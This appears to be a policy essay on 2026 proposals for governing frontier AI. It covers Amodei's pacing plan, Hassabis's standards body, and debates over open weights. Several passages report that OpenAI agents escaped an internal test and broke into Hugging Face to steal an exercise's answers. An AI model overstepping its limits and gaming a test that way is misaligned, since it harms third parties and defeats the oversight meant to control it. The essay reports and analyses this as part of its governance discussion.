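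Mythos was good evidence for rules on cyber risk but much weaker evidence for the rest of the proposal. In the same essay Amodei wrote only that biological risks "may soon follow" and that serious risks from autonomous AI might not be far behind. The argument for waiting that he made in 2024 therefore still applied to some of the dangers he now wanted to regulate, at least until the summer, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and provided evidence of the autonomy risks. A better defence of his timing is that a law must be ready before the danger arrives if passing it takes years, although that was already true in 2024.

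That June, Amadori of the campaign group ControlAI pointed out a larger gap in the proposal. Amodei wanted governments to have power over the deployment of powerful AI, but Amadori argued that they need to restrict its development, and to do so worldwide. The Hugging Face incident soon showed why this matters, because the agents escaped during an internal test and a rule that applied only to commercial releases would not have stopped them.

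Amodei had written that AI might soon resemble nuclear material more than aircraft, and that governments would then need to be more aggressive. Three months later, he published a plan for slowing AI development.

### The three steps of September 2026

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* begins with the step Anthropic could take alone, which is to embed evaluators from an organisation such as METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. The evaluators would check whether a developer kept its safety commitments and would report incidents. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to Amodei's comparison of these evaluators with bank supervisors, who are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties. An evaluator invited by a company can report a problem but cannot make the company fix it. Amodei's plan partly answers this objection, since he wants governments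 to require the same access at every frontier company. Until they do, evaluators can put pressure on a company mainly by making problems public.

The next step is for companies in democratic countries to agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei notes that some useful kinds of coordination are legally difficult and would need government support. Antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to produce less, and an agreement to delay better models could look very similar. The companies would also need to decide what they were limiting. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, likes the idea of choosing how fast AI develops but complains that no one knows what pacing means or how to implement it.

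In the third step, the democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as they could verify compliance. Amodei does not expect much from this. *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China* (Shultz, 2026) recounts a CBS interview in which he thought the United States and China could probably agree only on a ban on using AI to make biological weapons.

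Without a Chinese agreement, the democracies can delay their AI progress only by the length of their lead before China catches up. Amodei wrote that any slowdown should be "limited by the lead" that American companies hold, because otherwise Chinese projects would overtake them. Suppose the lead is L months, and American companies slow their progress to a fraction s of its normal speed while Chinese companies continue as before. The lead then shrinks by 1 − s months every month and runs out after L/(1 − s) months. At half speed, a six-month lead lasts a year. In that year the American companies make six months of progress instead of twelve, a delay equal to their original lead. A different speed would change how long the slowdown lasts but not the total delay.

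Amodei believes that an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. By his own rule, a slowdown that long requires a lead of 12 to 24 months. In May, Anthropic estimated the actual lead at "at least several months" and hoped that tighter controls would extend it to 12 to 24 months. Unless China slows down too, the slowdown Amodei wants therefore depends on the chip policy he supports. This conclusion may be too pessimistic, because it assumes that Chinese progress does not depend on American progress. If Chinese companies stay close partly by distilling American models, as Anthropic says they do, slower American progress would slow them too.

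### The five principles for legislation

On 30 November Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which turned parts of the plan into an outline for American law. Its five principles are risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing.

The first three extend Anthropic's June proposal to what happens inside a company. A developer would have to assess the risks of a new frontier model whenever it began training one or using one internally, and publicly disclose serious incidents. Government agencies, or outside bodies they license, would test the models, and every frontier company would have to admit embedded evaluators. The government could block internal training and use as well as commercial release, following a defined procedure to prevent secret or arbitrary decisions. This closes much of the gap that Amadori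 identified, though only in one country. It also goes further than OpenAI's public proposals of 2026, which include no licence or similar power.

The speed limit is the most original of the five. Amodei points out that companies have used AI to improve AI for years, for instance to write code that filters training data, so a complete ban would make little sense. He wants to prevent a model from building its successor, which then builds the next, with no human involvement or understanding. He proposes a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a significantly more capable new model to improve future frontier models. A qualified agency could make the wait much longer. Staff and evaluators could use the wait to look for problems in the new model before it influenced its successor.

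*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), by a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, estimates how much this rule would slow AI progress. If the rule began in January 2027 and covered every incremental improvement, it would delay AI that can fully automate AI research by about two months, and AI that can automate nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. These are medians from a model with very wide uncertainty. Lifland acknowledges that they are generous, because Amodei's rule covers only models with "significantly greater capabilities". A company could try to avoid the wait by making many small improvements, none significant on its own. Unless the agency measured the total gain since the last wait, the rule would accomplish very little.

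To pace AI development, Amodei favours blocking the training or deployment of models that cross certain capability thresholds unless safety and security have improved to match. Lifland prefers to cap the compute companies use for AI research. A cap is easier to check, since inspectors can count chips but will often disagree about whether a safety measure is good enough. Amodei's approach targets the danger more directly, because a fixed cap would restrain a safe project as much as a reckless one. But his approach relies heavily on a science of risk assessment that is still immature.

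Amodei would let states go further than the federal law in most areas, whereas OpenAI's June agenda would have a federal framework override state laws on the same risks. He also wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they obeyed every rule. These two proposals would not shield Anthropic from state law or lawsuits, which is some evidence that the plan is not purely self-protective. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with both and notes that Amodei again backed three bills to tighten chip controls.

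### When Amodei would accept a pause

In Part 2, Amodei rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that a pause would deny people great benefits, and that companies can build AI safely. He adds that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". He does not say what evidence would lead the company to stop, or who would decide, so outsiders could hardly tell if Anthropic broke this promise.

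Six days later, on 6 December, he set out a clearer condition in a social media post quoted in International Business Times' *Top AI Companies Keep Urging Caution With Its Development* (2026). He wrote that neither Anthropic nor the American industry should pause alone, but that if there were a "truly global, verifiable pause that included China", then "yes, we should do it". He thought such a pause was very unlikely, especially one that lasted long, but that governments should try to arrange it. According to The Express Tribune's *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does* (2026), he believes a pause could give researchers at least an extra year or two to work on safety.

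Amodei's commitment is conditional on others acting too. He would accept a global pause even though it would delay the benefits of AI, so his main objection is to stopping while China continues.

Lifland would reverse the order. He wants to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China was determined to race, the United States would resume development as slowly as it could without losing the race. He believes that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far more than the American lead allows, so an agreement is probably necessary. Amodei's approach protects the lead if China refuses. But if Lifland is right about the time required, a slowdown no longer than the lead will end before the safety work is done.

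### Denying chips while asking for restraint

Anthropic wants to keep advanced chips from China and wants China to be careful with AI. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* calls the proposed coalition of democracies "Cold War logic in AI clothing". Shultz thinks Amodei is inflaming relations with the country whose cooperation the United States most needs. Shultz also regards distillation as more a commercial problem for Anthropic than a threat to national security, although it can be both.

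Amodei's main answer is that most of his plan does not need China's consent. In the December post, he describes a "global slowdown" as more realistic than a pause. Democracies would regulate their own companies, while chip controls, better security and action against distillation would hold China back enough to make this feasible. China might also slow down a little on its own, because the Communist Party sees AI as a political threat, much as it saw its technology companies. Negotiation would add a few limited measures, such as incident hotlines and a ban on the most horrific military uses. Rivals often reach such agreements while competing in other areas, so chip controls need not prevent them.

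A global pause would require far more from China. In its May paper, Anthropic argued that safety talks go best when the United States has a large lead. This makes some sense, since a government that expects to lose a race has good reason to want everybody to stop. But a pause would also keep China in second place. The obvious concession is access to chips, but Amodei wants to keep export controls while seeking cooperation. The coalition offers chips to its members, but China could join only by giving up AI-powered repression, which Anthropic says the country already practises. American negotiators would therefore have little to offer China except their own restraint.

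The lead that Washington sees as a safety margin could also make China more dangerous, because Beijing might think it had one last chance to act. Bauschard cites a 2025 report by FP Analytics, the research arm of *Foreign Policy* magazine, which warned that Beijing might move against Taiwan or disrupt American AI projects if it thought American companies were close to AGI.

The slowdown might reduce that fear, since a leader who visibly holds back is less threatening than one who accelerates. It would also weaken Anthropic's earlier argument for seeking a lead. In January 2025 Amodei thought a temporary advantage might become lasting because AI would help build better AI, and in May 2026 the company argued more firmly that an advantage in compute would compound in this way. By November Amodei wanted a law to limit that process. If the law worked, the American lead would stop compounding,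 and keeping it would depend much more on the chip controls.

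## Google DeepMind: an industry-funded standards body

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed that a private standards body test frontier models under US government supervision, with AI companies paying most of the cost. Hassabis would make the tests voluntary at first and compulsory once they worked, whereas Amodei wants the government to be able to refuse approval from the start. Hassabis's plan is more modest than the international institutions he used to recommend, and Google has endorsed only parts of it.

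### Earlier ideas: CERN, the IAEA and DeepMind's 2023 paper

In an October 2023 interview with the *Guardian*, Hassabis proposed building international oversight in stages. Governments would start with a body like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which summarises the science for them. He then wanted a CERN for AI safety research, and perhaps one day an equivalent of the IAEA to audit AI projects. By early 2025 he described a more ambitious arrangement. Countries would do the last stages of AGI research together in a CERN-like project, an IAEA-like body would watch for unsafe projects elsewhere, and a kind of technical UN would decide how to use the results.

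DeepMind's researchers had already studied the question more systematically in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, which Lewis Ho of DeepMind wrote in July 2023 with ten co-authors, including Yoshua Bengio and researchers from OpenAI and several universities. The paper identifies tasks that might need to be done internationally and groups them into four possible institutions.

- A Commission on Frontier AI would help experts agree on what the technology can do and how dangerous it is.
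- An Advanced AI Governance Organisation would set safety standards, help governments apply them and possibly monitor compliance.
- A Frontier AI Collaborative would give countries access to advanced systems that they could not build themselves.
- An AI Safety Project would give a large group of researchers the compute and access to models that safety research needs.

Ho and his co-authors also discussed what could go wrong. A safety project might draw researchers away from the companies building the models, and those companies might not want to share their models. Wider access to powerful AI could spread dangerous abilities along with the benefits. A governance organisation might struggle to update its standards fast enough and to persuade the leading countries to join.

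Their list is useful for comparing later proposals. Altman's forum of July 2026 combines the governance organisation with the collaborative, because it offers access in return for following the rules. Hassabis's plan from the same month includes only the governance organisation and starts with one country.

### The July 2026 proposal

The proposal followed a confrontation in June. According to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), the Trump administration froze Anthropic's most powerful models overnight with an export-control order, and Anthropic spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release with no established procedure to follow. OpenAI, hoping to avoid the same treatment, agreed to launch GPT-5.6 only to partners the government had vetted. Hassabis called the episode "a bit of a wake-up call". Any developer would prefer a published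 test of known length to a sudden order, so the proposal makes commercial sense for Google whether or not it improves safety.

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis proposed that the United States set up a body modelled on FINRA, the private regulator of American brokers. Industry would provide most of the money, since the body would need to hire excellent engineers and buy enough compute to test large models. The board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers. Axios reported that Hassabis wanted independent members to hold a majority, but the published text does not specify this.

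The body would choose benchmarks, which are standard tests of ability. A model that scored above certain thresholds would count as "Frontier-class", and its developer would become a "Frontier Lab". Models below the thresholds, from start-ups or universities for example, would be exempt. Unlike a compute threshold, this definition would catch a dangerous model trained with little compute. But nobody can run the benchmarks until the model exists, and a developer might be able to avoid the label by making its model score badly.

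The body would also update the benchmarks regularly to keep pace with AI progress. If the thresholds rose with the best models, a model might be exempt even though an equally dangerous one had counted as frontier the year before. Hassabis told Axios that within 18 months, open models beyond any government's control could have today's cyber capabilities and far graver biological and nuclear ones. A rising threshold could exempt those models. The body could avoid this by keeping fixed thresholds for particular dangers, such as help with making a pathogen, and raising only the general ones.

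Frontier Labs would agree to publish model cards (documents describing a model's technical details), maintain strong internal cybersecurity, vet key staff and put enough resources into safety research. They would also share each new model with the body up to 30 days before release. The body would work with federal agencies and the US national laboratories to test for dangerous abilities in areas such as hacking and biology. It would also test for deception and attempts to get around safety restrictions. Reviewers would check whether people could read the model's reasoning and whether the developer watermarked AI-generated images.

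At first the developers would help design these tests. But a company that knows the questions can train its model to answer them without making it any safer in general. Hassabis therefore wanted the body to develop its own secret tests eventually, and to revise the whole set perhaps every quarter. Outside auditors would help.

All of this would be voluntary at first, so a developer could decline the review or release a model that had done badly in it. Hassabis expected companies to take part because the label would bring prestige, but Google and OpenAI have little need for a label to show that their models are important. Once the tests proved "effective and robust", he wrote, formal rules "could quickly follow", and a frontier model would have to pass before anyone could deploy it in the US market. He did not say who would decide when the tests were ready. As with FINRA, the government would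 have to give the rule legal force.

Hassabis also wanted the body to be able to coordinate "a slowdown in development among the Frontier Labs if deemed necessary". He did not say what would trigger a slowdown, how much the labs would slow down, or who would decide. The rest of the plan covers only the release of finished models, so the body would also need access to the labs' training and internal use of models to check whether they had slowed down.

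He hoped that the American framework would spur other countries to agree on shared standards. The compulsory stage would give them some reason to, because it could apply to every frontier model, open or closed, from any country. A Chinese company that wanted American customers would have to submit its model to a body that its American competitors funded. It could instead give up those customers, and if it released the model's weights, Americans could still download copies from abroad. The framework includes neither the CERN-like nor the IAEA-like body he had proposed earlier, and it does not explain how other governments would share control of the standards.

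### What came of his talks with Washington and the other laboratories

Hassabis had spent months building support for his proposal. According to Nicol-Schwarz (2026), he and Amodei each proposed US-led cooperation on AI at a private lunch with heads of state, including President Trump, at the G7 summit in June. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, agreed that the United States could lead such a coalition. Hassabis also briefed the administration, other laboratory leaders and European officials before publishing his framework. He told Axios that the administration's response was "very positive" and that he wanted the body running before the end of the year.

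The administration took up the idea and drafted an executive order for a self-regulatory organisation covering frontier developers, but the order did not win enough support inside the government, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta reportedly advised Trump against the plan (Gold, 2026, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*). The regulation in dispute was fairly mild. Constantin (2026), in *Washington's two AI regulator options are both industry-run*, noted in early September that industry would run the regulator under either model then being considered.

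The three laboratories went ahead without the government. The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reported that they were already discussing a standards body before Amodei's essay of 12 September, and OpenAI confirmed the work three days later. The laboratories tentatively called the body the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA) and hoped to launch it by early 2027. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) adds that they had originally wanted federal oversight and that nobody had set out what enforcement powers the new body would have.

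A Chinese report by 李, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, gives more detail. The White House had told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before it got further involved. SAFA would support outside testing before release, set rules for reporting incidents, certify auditors and define what the laboratories' earlier voluntary promises require in practice. The working group had not decided whether SAFA should test models itself, since CAISI, the government's testing body, already does some testing. Some members doubted that CAISI had the resources to do enough. Possible scientific advisers included Beth Barnes, who runs the evaluator METR, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board and advises CAISI. The group had not yet approached all the candidates.

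The private version differs from the July proposal in several ways.

| | Hassabis's first stage | Hassabis's later stage | SAFA, as reported in September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government role | Federal oversight and help with testing | Federal oversight, with market access at stake | No oversight planned |
| Tests before release | Voluntary | Compulsory for the US market | Support for outside tests, with SAFA's own role undecided |
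| Slowing development | Not included | Coordinated "if deemed necessary" | Not among the reported functions |
| Who takes part | Developers that volunteer | Every developer of a frontier-class model | Three founders, with Meta and many open-model developers probably outside the first round |

Without federal oversight, SAFA has no obvious way to reach the compulsory stage, and a slowdown would be legally riskier. In *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963), the US Supreme Court held the exchange liable under antitrust law for cutting off two brokers' firms without a hearing, which no government agency had the power to review. In *Gordon v. New York Stock Exchange* (1975), the Court allowed the exchange's members to fix their commissions because the Securities and Exchange Commission supervised those rates. The rulings depended on securities law and would not automatically protect AI companies.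 But they suggest that competitors who agree to delay their products are much safer if a federal agency has legal authority to approve the agreement.

The White House chose a looser arrangement on 29 September, when Google and other companies signed its voluntary accord. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reported that the vice president used the event to praise the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. The three laboratories do not appear to have launched SAFA by early December, so Hassabis seems likely to miss his original deadline.

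### How far Google agrees with Hassabis

Google is more cautious in its policy filings than Hassabis is in his essays. In June 2023, a month after Altman asked the Senate for a licensing agency, Google told the Commerce Department that it opposed a "Department of AI". It preferred a "hub-and-spoke" system, in which the National Institute of Standards and Technology would advise the regulators that already oversee banks, hospitals and other industries. A body like FINRA fits this position fairly well, because it would set technical standards without the need for a new federal agency.

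In March 2025 Google's comments on the White House's AI plan asked for national legislation to override the growing variety of state laws, especially those on frontier models. The company argued that a developer often cannot see or control how others use its model and so should not be responsible for their misuse. It also warned against broad disclosure rules that could reveal trade secrets. Hassabis's framework does not mention state laws or liability. The two plans could work together, with one national test replacing many state rules. But if Congress overrode state laws while the test was still voluntary, frontier developers could end up with fewer binding rules than they have now.

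Google objected on commercial grounds to an export control rule that the Biden administration issued in January 2025. The rule limited how much AI computing power American companies could place in many countries. Google said in its filing that the rule imposed "disproportionate burdens on U.S. cloud service providers", of which it is one of the largest. Anthropic, which rents its computing power, called for stricter controls in the same consultation. The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May 2025. Hassabis does not discuss chips in his framework, so it is unclear from the framework whether he would side with Anthropic or with Google, his employer.

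Until August 2026 Hassabis could at least influence Google's models directly. On 5 August he gave up running DeepMind to become its chair and Alphabet's chief scientist. In *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, written with Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, he told staff that he wanted time to focus on the big picture as AGI approached. Koray Kavukcuoglu, DeepMind's chief technology officer, took charge of Gemini, Google's main family of models. He became a senior vice president reporting to Pichai, but did not take Hassabis's title.

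Hassabis may have more time to negotiate in his new job, but he has less control over whether Google keeps any agreement he makes. Pichai told the same staff, "We have to continue to move fast". *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (Nolan, 2026) explains that Google was under pressure to catch up. Gemini 3.5 Pro was months behind its planned June launch, and senior researchers had left for OpenAI and Anthropic. Kavukcuoglu does not seem to have taken a public position on the standards body or on slowing down, although he now runs the work that a slowdown would affect.

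DeepMind has kept arguing for caution since the change. In September it opened the DeepMind Institute, which Hassabis leads with DeepMind's co-founder Shane Legg and James Manyika, a Google senior vice president. The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *DeepMind联合创始人警告：AI能力不能跑在安全前面* (2026) relays a *Financial Times* report in which Legg called Amodei's slowdown worth considering but said the companies still had to discuss how to do it. In one of the institute's first essays, the DeepMind researchers Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan warned of a decline in how well people can follow the reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. They thought competition could weaken companies' incentive to fix this and that regulation could help.

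Their warning supports one test in Hassabis's framework, which would check whether people can read a model's reasoning. It also criticises a competitor's product, so Google had little to lose by publishing it. Shah and Dragan argued that developers can keep making models more capable if they design them to stay transparent, a position that is easier for Google to accept than a slowdown.

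## Meta, xAI, Microsoft and the developers of open models

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all want frontier developers to answer to some shared authority, though they disagree about its powers. Most other developers want less oversight. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, thinks each company should set its own pace, while Mistral and Hugging Face think shared rules would mainly protect the leading American companies. xAI's Elon Musk has twice backed calls to slow AI development while continuing to build quickly himself. Microsoft proposed licences for both models and data centres in 2023, but has since focused on defending open-weight models, which would be hard to fit into a licensing system.

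### Meta: each laboratory sets its own pace

Zuckerberg made his main case for openness in a July 2024 letter, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*. He argued that releasing a model's weights stops a few companies from holding all the power and lets outsiders find flaws that the developer's staff would miss. Criminals would use open models too, but he expected governments and large institutions to keep smaller attackers in check by running the models on far more computing power. This is plausible for hacking, where defenders can use the same model to find and fix weaknesses first, but much less so for biological weapons, because extra computing power does little to stop a pathogen that is already spreading.

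Zuckerberg was open about his business reasons for giving away the Llama models. Meta earns its money from advertising, so releasing them for free cost it little revenue, and he did not want Meta to depend on a competitor's AI the way its apps depend on Apple's phones.

A year later, Zuckerberg wrote in *Personal Superintelligence* that everyone should have their own superintelligence, instead of a central one that automates all valuable work. But he added that Meta would need to be "careful about what we choose to open source", and the company now defends the right to release weights more firmly than it promises to release its own. In April 2026 it launched Muse Spark, the first of its new models, without releasing the weights, and said it hoped to open later versions.

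Zuckerberg answered Amodei's September essay within days. In a post quoted in ABC News' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026), he wrote that every laboratory has the responsibility and the incentive to train its models safely, and that each can act without the others. As an example, he said Meta had delayed its Muse agent by several months to make it safer, without first asking its competitors to do the same. Later that month he told NBC News that the industry did not need to coordinate, according to Reuters' *Zuckerberg pushes back against industrywide AI slowdown* (2026).

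He wrote that people will not want agents that disobey them, so a laboratory that neglects alignment will fall behind, and that courts will make a laboratory pay for any harm it causes. Kitson (2026), in *Meta chief pushes back on AI slowdown calls*, adds that he wanted a larger and more diverse group of outside evaluators, apparently a criticism of Anthropic, whose critics say it favours evaluators with close ties to the company.

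Customers do punish faults they notice, but no customer was using the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July, and the victim was another company. Liability can cover that kind of harm, but no company could pay for a true catastrophe, and payment often comes very late. In August, years after children had started using its platforms, Meta agreed to pay about $18 billion to settle claims by dozens of states that it had misled consumers about the platforms' risks to children.

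Zuckerberg also suggested that companies commit "the significant majority of compute" to serving people rather than racing towards recursive self-improvement. That would suit Meta, which has billions of users to serve. An auditor could check this commitment more easily than most safety promises, but it would not by itself limit the pace of AI development. If a company reserved 70% of its compute for users and then tripled its total, the 30% left for other work would equal 90% of its original total.

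### Musk and xAI: two calls to slow down

The pause letter that Musk signed in March 2023 called for a public, verifiable pause by all the key developers, and for a government moratorium if they did not agree quickly. Developers would use the time to write shared safety rules, which independent experts would audit. More than 30,000 people signed, but no leading laboratory paused. Altman complained that the letter lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed.

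Musk incorporated xAI the same month. In 2024 the company took 122 days to build a data centre in Memphis with 100,000 Nvidia chips, and it doubled that number about three months later. A developer that starts behind its rivals has an interest in their pausing, although Musk had been warning about AI for years before he founded xAI.

Musk's support for the California bill SB 1047 is better evidence that he means what he says about regulation. It would have required developers of the most expensive models to write safety plans, submit to audits and be able to shut their models down. Musk called it "a tough call" in August 2024 but said California should probably pass it, although it would have covered xAI too. OpenAI and Meta opposed it, and the governor vetoed it. In December 2025, however, xAI sued California over a law requiring developers to publish summaries of their training data.

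Gibson (2026) reports in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* that Musk repeated his view that AGI is more dangerous to humanity than nuclear weapons when he endorsed Amodei's essay in September 2026. Seven weeks earlier, he had said he "fully supported" an open letter against restricting open-weight models, as 杨 reports in *黄仁勋首推、马斯克转发*. In an interview that the same outlet covered that week, he compared AI to a rocket with a 20% chance of exploding and said he would still get on and enjoy the ride.

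These statements are compatible if Musk thinks that nobody can stop the race alone and would rather take part in it than watch. On that reasoning, he can sincerely believe in the danger and still build as fast as he can. Policymakers can therefore learn very little from his warnings about what SpaceXAI will do unless a law or agreement binds its competitors too.

### Microsoft: licences for models and data centres

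Microsoft published *Governing AI: A Blueprint for the Future* in May 2023, nine days after Altman asked the Senate for a licensing agency. The company's president, Brad Smith, proposed regulating AI in three layers: applications, the most capable models, and the data centres that run them. Existing regulators would handle most applications. Developers of highly capable models would need a licence, which would require them to tell the government about large training runs, assess the risks and test models before release.

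Data centres would need licences as well, and developers could deploy the most capable models only in licensed ones. Operators would have to know who their customers were and remain able to intervene if an AI system controlling something like a power grid went wrong. This would give regulators a second point of control, since even a developer that ignored its own licence would need somewhere to run the model. The licensing requirement would also favour companies that already operate large, secure data centres, including Microsoft, which is one of the biggest.

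Smith wanted countries to recognise each other's safety certifications for AI systems. He cited the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN agency whose common standards let an aircraft fly between countries without modification. Governments could do this without a world regulator, but they would have to trust each other's tests.

Microsoft still supports testing and federal technical standards. In November 2025 Mustafa Suleyman, the head of its AI division, also promised a "humanist superintelligence" that would stay under human control. That promise covers only Microsoft's own conduct, whereas the 2023 licence would have let a government check everyone's. In July 2026 the company moved in nearly the opposite direction by shepherding the open-weights letter that Musk endorsed, according to Willison (2026) in *Open letters about AI development*. The letter defines open-weight models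 as ones that anyone can run "on their own infrastructure", which the 2023 plan would have prevented for the most capable models. Microsoft could reconcile the two positions by supporting licences only for models above a high threshold and leaving weaker ones open, but the letter proposes no such threshold.

### Mistral and Hugging Face: the fear of entrenchment

Mistral, a Paris company that releases many open-weight models, had accused its American competitors of self-interest well before the September essay. In June 2026 its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, called their warnings "marketing of fear" and said that the regulation OpenAI and Anthropic wanted would "solidify monopolies", according to franceinfo's *Solidifier des monopoles* (2026). When Amodei later proposed a slowdown, Mistral rejected it and accused the American companies of using safety to entrench their dominance, as Loeve,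 Howcroft and Ersen (2026) report in *Europe’s AI firms, playing catch-up, challenge US calls for slowdown*.

Mistral added that the risks had been obvious for months. Ben Brooks of Black Forest Labs, a German developer of image models, objected to arbitrary thresholds separating large laboratories from newcomers because he thought they would discourage open work near the frontier. 金融界's *欧洲三家AI企业拒绝放缓开发，批美四巨头借安全担忧谋私利* (2026) reports both remarks and a lawsuit filed in California on 18 September. The plaintiffs accuse Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI of illegally agreeing to slow down, and say this would deprive customers of the better models that competition produces.

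Mensch went further at the end of the month. He called the American safety debate a cover for his rivals' "negligence" and said Mistral would not slow down, according to Constantin's *'A cover for the negligence'* (2026). In October he warned that Europe would get "leftovers" if it gave up on frontier AI, as Constantin reports in *Mistral and DeepL CEOs push back on Europe quitting frontier AI* (2026).

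Rules can entrench large companies because much of the cost of compliance is fixed. A test that costs €10 million is a minor expense for Google but a serious one for a start-up. This is an argument against expensive licences, but a weak one against a slowdown that applies only to the leading companies, since that would help Mistral catch up. Mistral would lose if the same limits applied to it, or if the leaders used the joint arrangements to set standards that suited themselves.

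France invited Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, to brief the same Security Council meeting as Altman and Amodei. He could speak as the head of a company that had been attacked. The French foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, explains in *Les Nations unies face aux puissances de l’intelligence artificielle* (2026) that OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face to steal the answers to the exercise they were supposed to solve.

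"The biggest risk is not powerful AI, it's asymmetry of powerful AI," Delangue told the Council. He meant the gaps between attackers and defenders, between a few companies and everybody else, and between a few countries and the rest of the world. He also said that similar incidents had happened inside frontier laboratories months earlier without anyone disclosing them. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Clément Delangue tells UN Security Council open-source AI helps defenders* that he wanted global standards for monitoring and disclosure, which would oblige developers to share full records of what their agents did. So Delangue does favour some binding international rules, but they would make laboratories disclose what they do without requiring anybody to get permission to build or release a model.

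His main evidence came from the defence. When his team asked closed frontier models for help, the models' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. Hugging Face instead used Nvidia's version of GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai.

This is a good argument for giving defenders capable models, but closed developers could do that too, by approving security teams in advance for less restricted versions. Hugging Face would then have depended on a company's approval in an emergency, possibly the company whose agents were attacking it. Open weights avoid that problem, but an attacker can download them just as easily.

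Delangue also has commercial interests. Three weeks before his speech, Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. Huang (2026), then Nvidia's chief executive, promised in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* that the site would stay open to every model builder and would not require Nvidia's chips. But Nvidia gains when thousands of organisations run their own models, because most of them will buy or rent its hardware. After Huang stepped down in November, with the purchase still pending, Delangue restated his commitment to open source, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Hugging Face défend l’IA open source après le départ de Jensen Huang* (2026). That month he also put the risk of human extinction from AI close to zero and called closed development the greater worry, according to 环球网's *Hugging Face CEO：AI“末日风险”几乎为零 封闭开发模式更值得警惕* (2026). Anyone who accepts that estimate will see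 little reason to slow down.

### Why open weights are hard to license or slow

An authority that grants a licence can usually reverse its decision later. The FAA can ground an aircraft, and a closed developer can withdraw a model, block a user or add a safeguard after something goes wrong. Once a developer releases a model's weights, nobody can recall the copies. People can also retrain them cheaply to remove the safeguards, so a regulator that tested the original has not tested the versions criminals will use. A regulator can still require permission before release, but once the weights are out, it cannot reverse its approval for the original or any modified version.

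California's legislators ran into this problem with SB 1047. They wanted developers to be able to shut down dangerous models, but the final text applied only to copies under the developer's control. That limit made the rule feasible for open-weight developers but exempted the copies that would be hardest to stop.

A coordinated slowdown has a different weakness, which is that open releases can help developers outside the agreement. If the leading companies agreed to wait 90 days before using a new model to build its successor, as Amodei suggests, and one of them released the weights, an outside developer could start building a successor with it immediately. Under Amodei's plan, the democracies' lead limits how long they can slow down, and open releases shorten that lead by helping followers catch up. Even if every American and European company joined, Chinese developers could keep releasing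 strong models.

Open-model developers replied in *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), their letter of 24 July. At the time, the US government was considering a ban on Chinese models, and Fortune (2026) reports that several AI leaders opposed it. Such a ban could have denied Hugging Face the Chinese model it had just used to defend itself.

The signatories concede that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control" and that modified versions are hard to trace. But they argue that closed models are not safe by default, because they can be stolen and can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect. They also argue that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. They want open models so that many researchers can find flaws, and they want policymakers to respond to demonstrated harms and avoid "premature restrictions".

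An advantage of open-weight models is that outside researchers can examine them without permission, whereas Amodei's embedded evaluators need a company or a law to give them access. But waiting for demonstrated harm is risky when nobody can undo the release that caused it. In a more careful version of the argument, the test is how much danger a release adds to what people can already do with existing models and tools. The US Commerce Department used this test in July 2024, when it found too little evidence to justify restricting open weights and recommended monitoring them instead. The test needs a fixed baseline, because if regulators compare each model only with the last one released, small increases can add up to a large danger that they never assessed.

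Twenty-five companies and groups signed the letter at first. Constantin (2026) pointed out in *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't* that the three biggest absentees were OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which sell closed models and would gain most from a crackdown on open ones. OpenAI and Google signed within weeks, and the list grew to more than 200 names, but it does not include Anthropic. Signing required little, since the letter does not commit anyone to releasing a model.

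### The EU Code of Practice: a choice with consequences

European law forced these companies to make a more concrete choice: whether to sign the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025. The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, the last of which covers only the most capable models. Signing is voluntary, but the AI Act's underlying duties apply even to companies that don't sign. Signing gives a company a recognised way to show that it complies. A company that refuses must prove compliance by other means and can expect more questions from regulators. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine companies that break the Act's rules for these models.

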